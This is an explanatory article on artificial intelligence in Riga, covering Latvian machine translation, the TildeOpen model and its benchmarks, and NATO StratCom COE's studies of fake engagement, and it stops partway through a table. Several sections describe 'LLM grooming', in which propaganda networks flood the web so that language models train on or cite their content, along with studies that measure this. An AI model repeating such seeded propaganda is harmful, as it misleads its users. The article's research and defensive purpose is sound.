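# Artificial intelligence in Riga: Latvian language technology, NATO research on AI disinformation, and government policy

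## Latvia's languages and the groups in Riga that taught computers Latvian

Artificial intelligence work in Riga, the capital of Latvia, focuses on software for the Latvian language and research on how propaganda spreads through social media and chatbots. Tilde, a private company, builds machine translation and in September 2025 released TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages. The Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the University of Latvia (AiLab) compiles dictionaries and text collections and writes software that analyses Latvian. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE), which NATO accredits but does not command, studies fake accounts and the sources that AI assistants cite. The bodies that run Latvia's AI policy are also in Riga.

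Latvian belongs to the Baltic branch of the Indo-European languages and has an estimated 1.5 million native speakers (Skadiņa, Bakanovs and Darģis, *First Steps in Benchmarking Latvian in Large Language Models*, 2025). Latvia had 1,860,565 residents at the start of 2025 (BB.LV, *Latvia Counts Latvians*, 2026). In a 2021 and 2022 survey of people aged 18 to 69, 62.0% used Latvian at home and 34.6% used Russian (Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia, *Latvian is mother tongue of 64 % of the population*). The Russian share is probably higher in Riga, where ethnic Latvians make up 48% of residents, compared with 63.5% nationally (BB.LV, 2026), though ethnicity is only a rough guide to language.

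AI developers have much less text to work with in Latvian than in Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) lists the text that Tilde assembled for its model, measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Latvian came to 9.8 billion tokens without repeats, Russian to 77.5 billion and English to 397.4 billion. French and German have exactly the same count, which suggests that Tilde capped the largest languages, so the true gap is probably wider. Latvian's small number of speakers only partly explains the shortage, because Estonian, which also has under three million speakers, supplied 15.4 billion tokens.

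Russian text is plentiful, but some of it is propaganda that Russian state-controlled media publish in bulk on the open web. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked the domains known for it and still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in what remained. A developer who wants to serve Latvia's residents therefore has too little Latvian text and can't trust all of the Russian text.

### How a language model learns, and what "LLM grooming" means

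A large language model (LLM) is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into tokens. In training, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If *p* is that token's probability, training lowers the average of −log *p* over the whole collection of text. Nobody enters grammar rules or facts; the parameters come to encode them because they help with prediction. A word form that occurs only a handful of times in the collection has little effect on the parameters. The result is a base model, which can only continue text, so developers usually tune it afterwards to follow instructions. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

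AI assistants add retrieval. They search the web, copy passages from the pages they find into the model's input and write an answer that cites them, without changing the model's parameters. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, explains why this matters for propaganda. An operator can keep a bad website out of retrieval by adding it to a blocklist, but DFRLab thinks only costly retraining can remove text that has already shaped the parameters.

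LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of propaganda online so that language models learn it or cite it. The term comes from the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group. In February 2025 it warned about the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites in many languages. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the network had 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites do no original reporting and recycle material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Because they seem to do little to attract human readers, the American Sunlight Project inferred that they were aimed at chatbots.

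To see whether the Pravda network's articles had reached AI training data, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of an archive that gains about two billion pages a month. Finding an article there also proves little about whether a particular model was trained on it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biolabs in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The model did not reproduce text from a different Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training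 data.

The evidence on retrieval conflicts. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Manchester and from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the site to support the false claim. Nearly all the citations followed prompts about obscure details that no mainstream outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, topics with so few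 reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results.

The numbers from Alyukov and colleagues are more trustworthy than NewsGuard's, but their contrast between grooming and data voids seems exaggerated. A propagandist who wants to be cited would do well to write about topics nobody else covers, and the team acknowledges that someone can create a void on purpose. They also used only English prompts. A language with little text online should have more voids than English, which is a reason to run such tests in Latvian and the other Baltic languages, as StratCom COE has since done.

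### Why Latvian is hard for translation software

English marks the role of a noun with word order and prepositions. Latvian marks it mostly with the ending, so the single English form "Riga" corresponds to five:

| Case | Latvian | In a phrase | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | Rīga | Rīga aug | Riga is growing |
| Genitive | Rīgas | Rīgas ielas | the streets of Riga |
| Dative | Rīgai | palīdzēt Rīgai | to help Riga |
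| Accusative | Rīgu | redzēt Rīgu | to see Riga |
| Locative | Rīgā | dzīvot Rīgā | to live in Riga |

Ordinary nouns have plural forms as well, and adjectives change to agree with them. Software that treats each form as a separate word has only a fraction of the examples to learn each one from. Translation into Latvian suffers most, because the program has to choose an ending that the English noun doesn't indicate. When Skadiņa and colleagues ran the same passages through the commercial translator DeepL in both directions, its translations scored 0.43 into English and 0.36 into Latvian for how closely they matched human translations, where 1 is a perfect match.

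### Tilde's translation systems

Tilde has worked on such problems in Riga since 1991, the founding date given in European Stack's directory page *AI-powered machine translation for EU languages and institutions*. Its earlier translation engines were statistical. Such a system needs parallel text, the same content in two languages. It works out which words and phrases correspond across millions of sentence pairs and stores the pairings with their frequencies in a phrase table. It then builds a translation from the phrases that score best together, using a separate model of the target language to judge fluency. A plain phrase table treats *Rīgu* and *Rīgai* as unrelated entries. A neural system turns the source sentence into lists of numbers and produces the translation piece by piece, and it can learn that related forms behave alike.

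The change from statistical to neural translation is easiest to follow in *Tilde's Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017* (Pinnis, Krišlauks and colleagues, 2017). WMT is an annual conference on machine translation at which teams translate the same news articles and compare results. In its "constrained" category, teams may train only on data that the organisers supply, which for English and Latvian meant 4.51 million sentence pairs, 1.92 million of them distinct. Neural systems are more sensitive to bad pairs than statistical ones are, so Tilde filtered its data strictly. It removed very long sentences, pairs in which one side was less than 0.3 times as long as the other, text in the wrong language, corrupt characters, and pairs with little content in common. It also found it effective to check for pairs in which a number appeared on only one side, since those sentences probably didn't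 belong together. Filtering left 1.61 million pairs. For its unconstrained systems, Tilde added its own data library and had 12.69 million pairs after filtering.

To enlarge the small set, the team took news text that existed only in the target language and used a preliminary system to translate it into the source language. This "back-translation" produces pairs with a machine-made source side and a genuine target side, so the model still learns to produce real Latvian. The team also added artificial pairs in which a placeholder replaced some of the words, and the constrained training set grew to about 6.2 million pairs.

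Byte pair encoding, the usual way to cut words into pieces, merges letter sequences that often occur together. It ignores grammar, so it can cut two forms of one word in different places. To separate endings from stems, Tilde first ran a morphological analyser, a program that recognises Latvian stems and endings, and then applied byte pair encoding. This split *startu*, the accusative of the Latvian word for "start", into *start* and *u*. When Latvian was the source language, Tilde also gave the neural network the dictionary form and a grammatical tag for each piece.

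Rare names remained a weakness of the neural model, which translated 34–44% of names correctly in a first check of the English–Latvian system, compared with about 70% for the statistical model. Pinnis had already proposed chaining the two in *Towards Hybrid Neural Machine Translation for English-Latvian*, and the team did so for WMT in both translation directions. The neural system translated the sentence with placeholders for the rare words, and the statistical system filled them in. In one test sentence, the neural system alone rendered the athlete's name *Ikaunieces-Admidiņas*, which is in the genitive, as "Isolence-Admidias". The chained system restored the nominative and wrote "Ikauniece-Admidina".

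The repair barely changed the constrained English–Latvian score on the whole test, which rose from 19.49 to 19.52 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Moving from statistical to neural translation had helped far more, as Pinnis and colleagues' statistical system scored 12.98 on the same data. With the larger data the two methods tied on BLEU, but professional translators still preferred the neural output in a blind comparison. Tilde beat the other teams in the constrained English–Latvian category, where the runner-up scored 18.03. Tilde reports that human judges ranked it first for translation into Latvian and joint first with Google Translate for translation into English. These were good results for a small firm, but the language pair was new to most of its rivals, and the systems used an earlier generation of technology. *Tilde at WMT 2020* (Krišlauks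 and Pinnis, 2020) describes a later entry, for English and Polish, that used the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and kept Tilde's grammatical word splitting.

The best-known public use of this work is Hugo.lv, the Latvian state's language platform, which is free to every resident. Tilde built its translation service under a government commission. The service translates between Latvian and English and from Latvian into Russian, and Tilde connected it to Latvija.lv, the portal for state services, so Russian-speaking residents can read official pages that exist only in Latvian. The Culture Information Systems Centre, a state body, runs the platform, which also offers terminology management and speech recognition, according to Hugo.lv's *Terms of Service for the State Administration Language Technology Platform*. In a presentation on the service, Vasiļevskis,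 now Tilde's chief executive, reported more than 1.4 million visits and 300 million translated words for 2019. The operator claims that Hugo.lv translates much better than other online services because Tilde adapted it to state documents, which is plausible for official prose. A more certain advantage is that the text of confidential documents does not go to a third party.

Tilde has since added TildeOpen to its own translation platform, which is separate from the state service Hugo.lv. Tilde launched the platform on 26 February 2026 for 34 languages. Anyone can use it, and organisations can also install the model on their own machines. Tilde did not mention Hugo.lv in the announcement, and there is no good reason to assume that the state service changed engines at the same time. The 2017 systems could only translate between Latvian and English, whereas TildeOpen is a general language model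 that Tilde later adapted for translation.

### The AI Laboratory's dictionaries, corpora and models

AiLab dates from 1992 and belongs to the university's Institute of Mathematics and Computer Science (IMCS). Much of its output is language data and tools that other people's software needs. The autumn 2026 edition of its dictionary, Tēzaurs, had more than 415,000 entries from 350 sources, with inflection tables (AiLab, 2026), and anyone may download it in machine-readable form. A companion toolkit, begun in 2006, contains about 144,000 Latvian words and the rules for inflecting them. Given *Rīgā*, a tool of this kind returns the dictionary form *Rīga* and the label "locative singular"; it can also generate *Rīgā* from *Rīga*. The toolkit has a smaller version for Latgalian, the regional language of eastern Latvia.

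The laboratory also gathers corpora, collections of text chosen and labelled for study. The Balanced Corpus of Modern Latvian, which mixes different kinds of writing so that no single one dominates, has 123 million words, a small number by the standards of language models. For *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, Znotins (2026) trained a simple statistical model on this corpus and used it to grade pages from the open web, discarding those whose wording scored as too improbable to be fluent Latvian. This and other filters left 6.43 billion words. Korpuss.lv, the national corpora site, lists 246 hours of Latvian speech recordings and 15 hours of Latgalian from a public collection drive. AiLab also offers a transcription and subtitling service.

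Znotins used his 6.43 billion words to train encoders. An encoder takes in a whole sentence and outputs numbers that describe each token in context, which other programs use to sort documents, find names or search. The laboratory's first encoder, LVBERT (2020), was a Latvian version of Google's BERT trained on about half a billion tokens, mostly from news. The best of the new ones, lv-deberta-base, was trained differently, by having to detect which tokens in a sentence a small helper network had replaced. Znotins compared his encoders with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was given a few worked examples in its prompt.

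| Task in Latvian (measure) | LVBERT | lv-deberta-base | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets (correlation × 100) | 46.0 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| Spotting ungrammatical sentences (correlation × 100) | 52.9 | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Finding names (F1) | 85.2 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| Answering questions from a passage (F1) | 24.5 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (% correct) | 58.6 | 76.2 | 98.5 |

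Both Latvian models have 111 million parameters, so the gains over LVBERT come from better data and training, not size. The comparison with GPT-5 is less even, because the encoders were trained on around a thousand examples of most tasks (400 for the last one), while GPT-5 was given only a few. Still, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer beat GPT-5 at judging Latvian grammar. GPT-5 was far ahead on common-sense reasoning, where even Google's open-weight Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 96.1%.

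### How well large models handle Latvian

AiLab has also tested large language models on their own. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Darģis, Bārzdiņš and colleagues (2024) gave models Latvian high-school exams and found that some open models came close to GPT-4 at understanding text but were weak at writing an analysis of it. In 2025, Skadiņa and colleagues used Belebele, a set of 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, and counted an answer only if the model got it right three times in a row. GPT-4o scored 94% in Latvian and 95% in English, and the best open-weight models reached 91–92%. Small models did much worse in Latvian than in English. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 63% in Latvian and 87% in English. On *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a separate test of broad knowledge, the top model, OpenAI's o1, scored 88.8% in Latvian and 92.8% in English.

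Part of the apparent weakness of language models in Latvian comes from the tests, many of which are machine-translated from English. When a person corrected the translated sociology questions in one benchmark, the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro rose from 81.8% to 90.9%.

Multiple-choice questions, however, do not require a model to write Latvian. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025) tested writing in *Localizing AI*. All three worked at Tilde, which released a competing model later that year. They asked several models ten open questions, such as when the Soviet Union collapsed, and had native-speaker linguists mark every wrong ending, invented word and broken construction. In Latvian, GPT-4o made errors in 2.5% of words, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters in 6.0%, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion in 11.3%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion in 18.5%. Gemma 2 had answered 91% of the Belebele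 questions correctly in the same study, so a model can understand Latvian well and still make a mistake in every second or third sentence it writes.

Bergmanis and colleagues later drew on this evaluation to explain why Europe needs TildeOpen, saying that Llama 3 makes an error in about one of every six words. That figure fits the smaller Llama model, whose error rates for Latvian and Lithuanian average 15.7%, but it overstates the larger model's error rate. The 18.5% rate comes from only 362 words. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues also ran compressed copies of the models, and they found that compression lowered the larger Llama's score on the Latvian reading test by 12 percentage points but barely changed Gemma's. Skadiņa and colleagues used a less compressed copy of that Llama model and a different prompt, and it scored 87% on Belebele, compared with 78% in the Tilde team's test. The order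 of the models is believable, but the exact rates are pilot results for models that are now old.

Czech has as many difficult word endings as Latvian, yet the same models handled it much better. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues infer that the errors depend more on the amount of training text than on the structure of the language. More training text in a language does seem to fix a model's grammar. Two older Llama 2 models that the firm Neurotechnology had trained further on Lithuanian made errors in only about 1% of words in that language, fewer than GPT-4o. But they answered just four or five of the ten questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered nine.

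## How TildeOpen was built and how well it works

Tilde trained TildeOpen from scratch on 34 languages and gave smaller languages more weight than their share of the web. Neurotechnology instead retrained an American model for Lithuanian, an approach that helps one language at a time. Most of the details here come from a paper by Bergmanis and colleagues, which appeared in March 2026, six months after the model.

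### Funding and computing

The European Commission supported the work mainly with computing time. In June 2024 Tilde was one of four winners of the Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition for small and medium-sized firms. According to Tilde, the winners shared €1 million and 8 million computing hours, and its share of the computing time was 2 million GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. A GPU hour is one hour of use of a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once.

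The team used 768 GPUs for about 1.5 million GPU hours, equivalent to 81 days of continuous training, but the run took four months. According to Tilde's public diary (Tilde, 2025), training started on 15 March 2025, reached the halfway point on 12 May after delays from software bugs and waits for GPUs, and ended by 16 July.

TildeOpen has 30.7 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, or about 3.7 × 10²³ for TildeOpen's 2 trillion tokens. Its closest rival, EuroLLM-22B, a European model from a group led from Lisbon, has 22.6 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. Tilde therefore used roughly a third less computation.

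### A tokenizer that treats languages alike

TildeOpen's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding and has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. This method builds tokens by merging the most frequent letter sequences in a sample of text. If one language makes up most of the sample, it gets most of the long tokens, and words in other languages break into many short tokens.

Bergmanis and colleagues corrected for this by trial and error. They trained a tokenizer, ran it on the same sentences in many languages, changed each language's share of the sample and trained it again. They stopped when a sentence took a similar number of tokens in each of 17 "focus languages", including Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, German, Russian and Ukrainian.

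A model writes one token at a time, so if a sentence needs twice as many tokens in Latvian as in English, the model takes about twice as long to write it, and a provider that charges by the token charges double. TildeOpen's first version could take in 8,192 tokens at once, so a tokenizer that used twice as many tokens for Latvian would also halve the amount of Latvian text the model could read at once.

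LUMI reports that TildeOpen is 41% more efficient than Llama 3 for Latvian and 24% more efficient than GPT-4o, but doesn't define efficiency. If 41% means more text per token, TildeOpen needs 29% fewer tokens than Llama 3 for the same Latvian text. LUMI also wrongly lists all 24 official EU languages as covered. Tilde left out Greek to avoid the complication of another alphabet.

### The training text and its three phases

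Most of the text came from public web collections that other research groups had compiled. Tilde added some specialist sources, including AiLab's dictionary Tēzaurs. The team then deleted spam sites, repeated passages and pages that looked like noise, such as those with fewer than 50 words or too many digits. It replaced telephone numbers, bank details and other personal data with invented details.

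To narrow the gap between languages, the team repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. Repeating Latvian's 9.8 billion tokens about 2.35 times on average produced 22.9 billion, or 1.1% of the 2 trillion training tokens. English text was not repeated, and its 397.4 billion tokens make up about 20%. The repetition reduced the ratio of English to Latvian tokens from 41:1 to 17:1.

Repeating training text uses computing time without adding information, and a model that sees a text too often may memorize it. Bergmanis and colleagues checked for memorization with 965 documents from the last part of the training data. They gave the model the first half of each document and compared its continuation with the real second half. The overlap was substantial in 51 cases, mostly in computer code and parallel text, which are predictable anyway. None of the 51 was in the Latvian set, so the repetition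 seems to have done little harm there.

The team also controlled the order in which the model saw the languages:

| Phase | Tokens | Share of training | Mix of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 billion | 7.5% | Even |
| Middle | 1.35 trillion | 67.5% | Close to the natural amounts |
| Last | 500 billion | 25% | Even |

The even phases give small languages equal weight at the start and end of training, while the middle phase lets the model use the much larger supply of English, French and German text. The schedule adds no Latvian text. An equal share of the 650 billion tokens in the even phases would be about 19 billion for each language, so roughly four-fifths of the Latvian text probably appeared in those phases. The split can't have been exactly even, because Latgalian had only 30 million tokens. Tilde used the end of training to balance the languages. Developers often save their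 best data for this stage, when adjustments to the parameters become smaller and no later training overwrites them.

Other European projects have made different choices. By Bergmanis and colleagues' count, EuroLLM devotes about half its training data to English and 9% to all European languages except the largest. OpenEuroLLM reports that its newer base model, Prelude 9B, was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, about 80% of them English. The other 20% is still about 2 trillion tokens, as many as TildeOpen was trained on in total. A model trained mostly on English can therefore be trained on more text in other languages too, though the web contains far less than 2 trillion tokens of Latvian.

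### The filter on Russian text

Tilde filtered Russian more strictly than any other language. For every language, it first blocked whole domains, including Russian state media under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council, has restricted. Because some propaganda remained in the Russian text, Tilde also filtered that text by topic.

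For this it used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics without anyone defining them beforehand. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The method sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters, and the team removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. These held about 5% of the documents.

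The paper's main reason is that Russian law has distorted what people write. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and a law on "LGBT propaganda" restricts what anyone may publish on that subject. Most Russian text online comes from inside Russia, so a model trained on it would present enforced opinions as common ones. The paper also cites NewsGuard's disputed figure on chatbots and the Pravda network, but the argument about censorship doesn't depend on it.

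The filter is crude because it sorts by subject. A Russian article condemning the invasion uses many of the same words as one praising it, so the team probably deleted both. Propaganda in an article on another subject, such as energy prices, could pass. Bergmanis and colleagues admit that strict filtering may also have deprived the model of some social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. Such a loss would matter to the many Latvian residents who speak Russian at home.

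Tilde advertised "safeguards against Russian disinformation" in an October 2025 press release, *Latvian AI company Tilde enters the global AI race* (GlobeNewswire, 2025). No published test shows whether the filter changed the model's answers, and the paper lists Russian propaganda among the biases that the model might still reproduce. Tilde could run an inexpensive first test by giving the same Russian and Latvian prompts to TildeOpen and to a model without the filter, using a set as small as that of Alyukov and colleagues.

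### Test results

Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with three other base models: a preview version of EuroLLM-22B, the Spanish 40-billion-parameter model ALIA, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They first measured how well each model predicts ordinary text. Because the models use different tokenizers, they averaged −log *p* over characters instead of tokens and took the exponential to get the perplexity per character, where lower is better. For the Baltic languages, TildeOpen improved on EuroLLM by 7.8% and on Gemma 2 by 13.8%. This is good evidence because the test closely resembles what all four models do in training, and scores are hard to improve with practice questions.

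The other tests were standard. MultiBLiMP measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair, one of which is ungrammatical. Belebele tests reading, and MMLU tests general knowledge with questions translated from English. The exams are real school-leaving papers from nine countries or language areas, none of them Latvian. The Latvian figures are from the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where Tilde lists results by language.

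| Test (% correct) | TildeOpen | EuroLLM preview | ALIA | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP), average | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Grammar, Latvian | 99.1 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 91.6 |
| Reading (Belebele), average | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Reading, Latvian | 84.6 | 84.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU), average | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| National exams, average | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

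In the Latvian grammar test, TildeOpen chose the wrong sentence in 0.9% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for EuroLLM and 8.4% for Gemma 2.

Most of TildeOpen's average lead over EuroLLM in reading comes from Icelandic and Serbian, which EuroLLM does not support. Without those two languages, the gap shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.6. The models tie in Latvian, and EuroLLM is ahead in Lithuanian by 85.2% to 83.3%. Bergmanis and colleagues suggest that EuroLLM and ALIA did worse on the exams because they are overfitted to American subjects or struggle with questions written in the original language. But on the exams, too, EuroLLM fell behind mainly in languages it was not built for, in this case Albanian, Macedonian and Serbian. In the other six languages, it is 0.3 points ahead of TildeOpen.

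Gemma 2 beats all three European models by a wide margin on knowledge. Balanced training made TildeOpen good at writing small languages, but it did not give the model as much factual knowledge as Gemma 2.

The reading scores also aren't comparable with those from AiLab's tests, which used models tuned to follow instructions. All four models here are base models, and each question is preceded by five worked examples.

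In the test most relevant to Latvian readers, two professional editors, both native speakers, checked Latvian texts written by TildeOpen, EuroLLM and Gemma 2. They counted grammar and punctuation mistakes, invented words, poor style and phrases borrowed from English. TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, EuroLLM about three and Gemma 2 nearly ten. Two others did the same for Estonian, where TildeOpen did slightly worse than in Latvian but still made little more than half as many errors as EuroLLM.

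The samples were small, with 2,652 Latvian words from TildeOpen, 2,116 from EuroLLM and 3,957 from Gemma 2. TildeOpen therefore made fewer than 27 mistakes, and EuroLLM about 63. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the grammar scores. But Bergmanis and colleagues do not report what the models were asked to write or whether the editors knew which model wrote each text. In Tilde's earlier study, Gemma 2's error rate in Latvian was 6.0%, so the rates vary a good deal with the texts and the marking rules.

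The translation test was the fairest of the comparisons. Tilde tuned both TildeOpen and EuroLLM on the same 2 million documents, for the same number of steps, and had them translate from six languages into more than twenty. It scored the results with COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. TildeOpen averaged 0.834, about halfway between EuroLLM's 0.825 and the 0.842 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Tilde ran in July 2025 for reference. When translating from English, the direction most people need, TildeOpen scored 0.843, much closer to EuroLLM's 0.834 than to GPT-4.1's 0.865. To check that its tuning had not handicapped EuroLLM, Tilde compared its tuned version with the one EuroLLM's developers had published, and the two differed by only 0.003.

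### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Bergmanis and colleagues credit the balanced schedule for the good grammar. They may be right, but the gain could equally come from the repeats, the cleaner text, the tokenizer or, in the comparison with EuroLLM, the additional 8 billion parameters. They ran no ablation, which would mean retraining the model with one component removed to see what changed. Each full-size run would have taken another 1.5 million GPU hours, but other developers could have learned whether to copy the schedule from a much smaller pair of models, trained with and without the even phases.

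The choice of rival models also favoured TildeOpen. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Google had replaced it with Gemma 3 before TildeOpen finished training. TildeOpen's developers say they left out models that learn from the output of larger ones because they wanted to judge their own training methods. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a ministry choosing a model wants the best one available, however it was made.

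TildeOpen did poorly for its size in an early outside test. In September 2025 jglowa asked for standard scores in *Benchmark evaluation*, a discussion on Hugging Face, and a developer of EuroEval, an independent set of tests for European languages, ran the model. jglowa noted that even Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had scored higher. Bergmanis replied that competitors had included practice questions for such tests in their training data and that the EuroEval run had probably used version 1.0 of TildeOpen, which was trained without them. Tilde had since added MMLU's practice questions to version 1.1, and he said this had made the model better at tests but not much smarter. He also objected that the tests were translations of American ones, but the EuroEval developer pointed out that this was true of only two of its seven Latvian datasets, and Bergmanis conceded the point.

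Bergmanis's complaint about practice questions is fair, and also applies to Tilde's own results. The paper's average scores for grammar, reading and exams are identical to those Tilde published for version 1.1. TildeOpen is nine points behind Gemma 2 on MMLU, even with the practice questions.

There seems to be no published test of TildeOpen against the leading models of 2026. The nearest thing is indirect. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares the finished EuroLLM with its preview and with newer models in the 24 official EU languages, all tuned to follow instructions:

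| Model | General knowledge (%) | Translation (COMET × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B preview | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B final | 65.6 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 80.6 | 82.2 |

EuroLLM's translation did not improve between the preview and the final version, so TildeOpen's small lead over the preview probably holds for the final model. Gemma 3 translates about as well as EuroLLM, so TildeOpen may be slightly ahead of Gemma 3 too, though the two studies tested translation between different sets of languages. TildeOpen is almost certainly far behind Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in knowledge.

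Commercial models are probably ahead of TildeOpen too. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) tested 32 models on tasks written for Estonian and found that the flagship commercial models consistently beat the open ones. Further training on Estonian clearly improved open models, which supports Tilde's view that a base model with good grammar is worth building on. TildeOpen's main advantage over a commercial service is that an organisation can run it on its own machines and send no documents abroad.

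Anyone who does so will have to test its safety first. Tilde did not train the model to refuse harmful requests and has not systematically checked it for toxic language or for social or political bias. Bergmanis and colleagues say that suitable tests do not exist for Latvian, Lithuanian or most of the model's other languages, and that translated American tests would measure American stereotypes. They are right about translated tests, but Tilde employs linguists who could write a few dozen Latvian questions, and even a small test would be more useful than none.

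Tilde has been fairly open about everything else. OSAI Index's *TildeOpen*, an independent rating from December 2025, confirmed that the parameters and training code were public but criticized Tilde for not explaining how it filtered and sampled the data. The paper, published since then, explains most of this.

### Later versions and users

In 2026 Tilde released a version that can process 65,536 tokens at once, eight times as many as before. The model marks each token's position by rotating some of its numbers through an angle that grows along the text. A technique called YaRN slows the rotation, so that distant positions produce angles close to those the model was trained on. Tilde also trained the model further on long documents. It reports almost the same scores as before, with 99.0% on grammar and 84.1% on reading. To test long texts, Tilde hid a sentence among English essays and checked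 whether the model could complete it from memory. Success on this test shows that the model can find a phrase, but it is weak evidence that the model can follow an argument through a long Latvian contract.

Both versions are base models that need tuning for practical work, and Tilde has had ample computing time for that. EuroHPC JU's *TildeLM Instruct* records a grant of 35,000 node hours on LUMI, from June 2025 to May 2026, to tune the model for translation, summarising and answering questions. Tilde's diary mentions a further 1.2 million GPU hours on JUPITER, a newer European supercomputer. In July 2025 Tilde promised to publish the tuned models on Hugging Face. By September 2026 it had eight models there, the two base versions and six compressed ones for a Czech–German translation contest, but no general instruction-tuned model.

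Tilde appears to be keeping its tuned models for its own products. These include the translation platform it opened in February 2026 and a platform for organisations that want to run AI on their own infrastructure. Tilde presented the latter in Lithuania on 23 September 2026, according to 15min's *„Tilde“ pristatė pirmąją Lietuvoje nuosavu kalbos modeliu paremtą DI platformą organizacijoms*.

Outside developers have filled part of the gap. martinsu's *New all layer 160M token finetune tildeopen-30b-mu-instruct* offers a version tuned to follow instructions in several languages, though martinsu describes its test results as little more than a check that nothing had broken. Hugging Face also hosts a Slovak version by Marek Suppa, and Bogula's *TildeOpen-30B · PINKpro (DE, 64k)* presents a German learning assistant for subjects such as sales and leadership. These are small projects. In September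 2026, Hugging Face showed about 1,300 monthly downloads of the original model and under 600 of the long-context version, though a download does not mean that anyone used the model.

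## How NATO's centre in Riga measures fake accounts and AI answers

Tilde filtered Russian text to keep propaganda out of its model. StratCom COE measures how much propaganda and fake activity gets past the companies that run social media and AI assistants.

Seven countries, including Latvia, Germany and the United Kingdom, founded the centre, NATO StratCom COE, in 2014, and others, including the United States, joined later. The centre says that its member countries finance and staff it, and that it does not speak for NATO. Each member has one vote on a steering committee that approves the research programme and the budget. The centre lists an official of Latvia's Ministry of Defence as the committee's chair. The governments that pay for the research are also targets of Russian propaganda, so there is reason to examine how the centre gets its numbers.

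NATO StratCom COE's research on bots dates from 2017, when it published the first issue of *Robotrolling*, a quarterly on automated social media accounts. Its researchers found that bots wrote 84% of Russian-language Twitter posts and 46% of English-language ones about NATO's presence in the Baltic states and Poland. Most of the bots' posts were apolitical spam, and the researchers saw no large coordinated campaign.

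To get those percentages, the researchers had to judge which accounts were bots. Bay and Fredheim (2019), in *Falling Behind*, avoided this by buying fake engagement themselves. They spent €300 on likes, comments, views and followers, mostly for posts of their own that real users were unlikely to notice, and identified 18,739 accounts that delivered them. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the engagement was still online. The centre has repeated the test in most years since.

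### The 2025 test of seven platforms

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team set up four accounts on each of seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. It then bought followers, likes, views, shares and comments from ten sellers and identified 30,011 inauthentic accounts that delivered them. It tracked the engagement on each post for four weeks and checked after five weeks whether the accounts still existed.

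| Platform | Accounts removed, 2025 (%) | Engagement still online, 2025 (%) | Engagement still online, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 96 | 70.4 | 99.3 |
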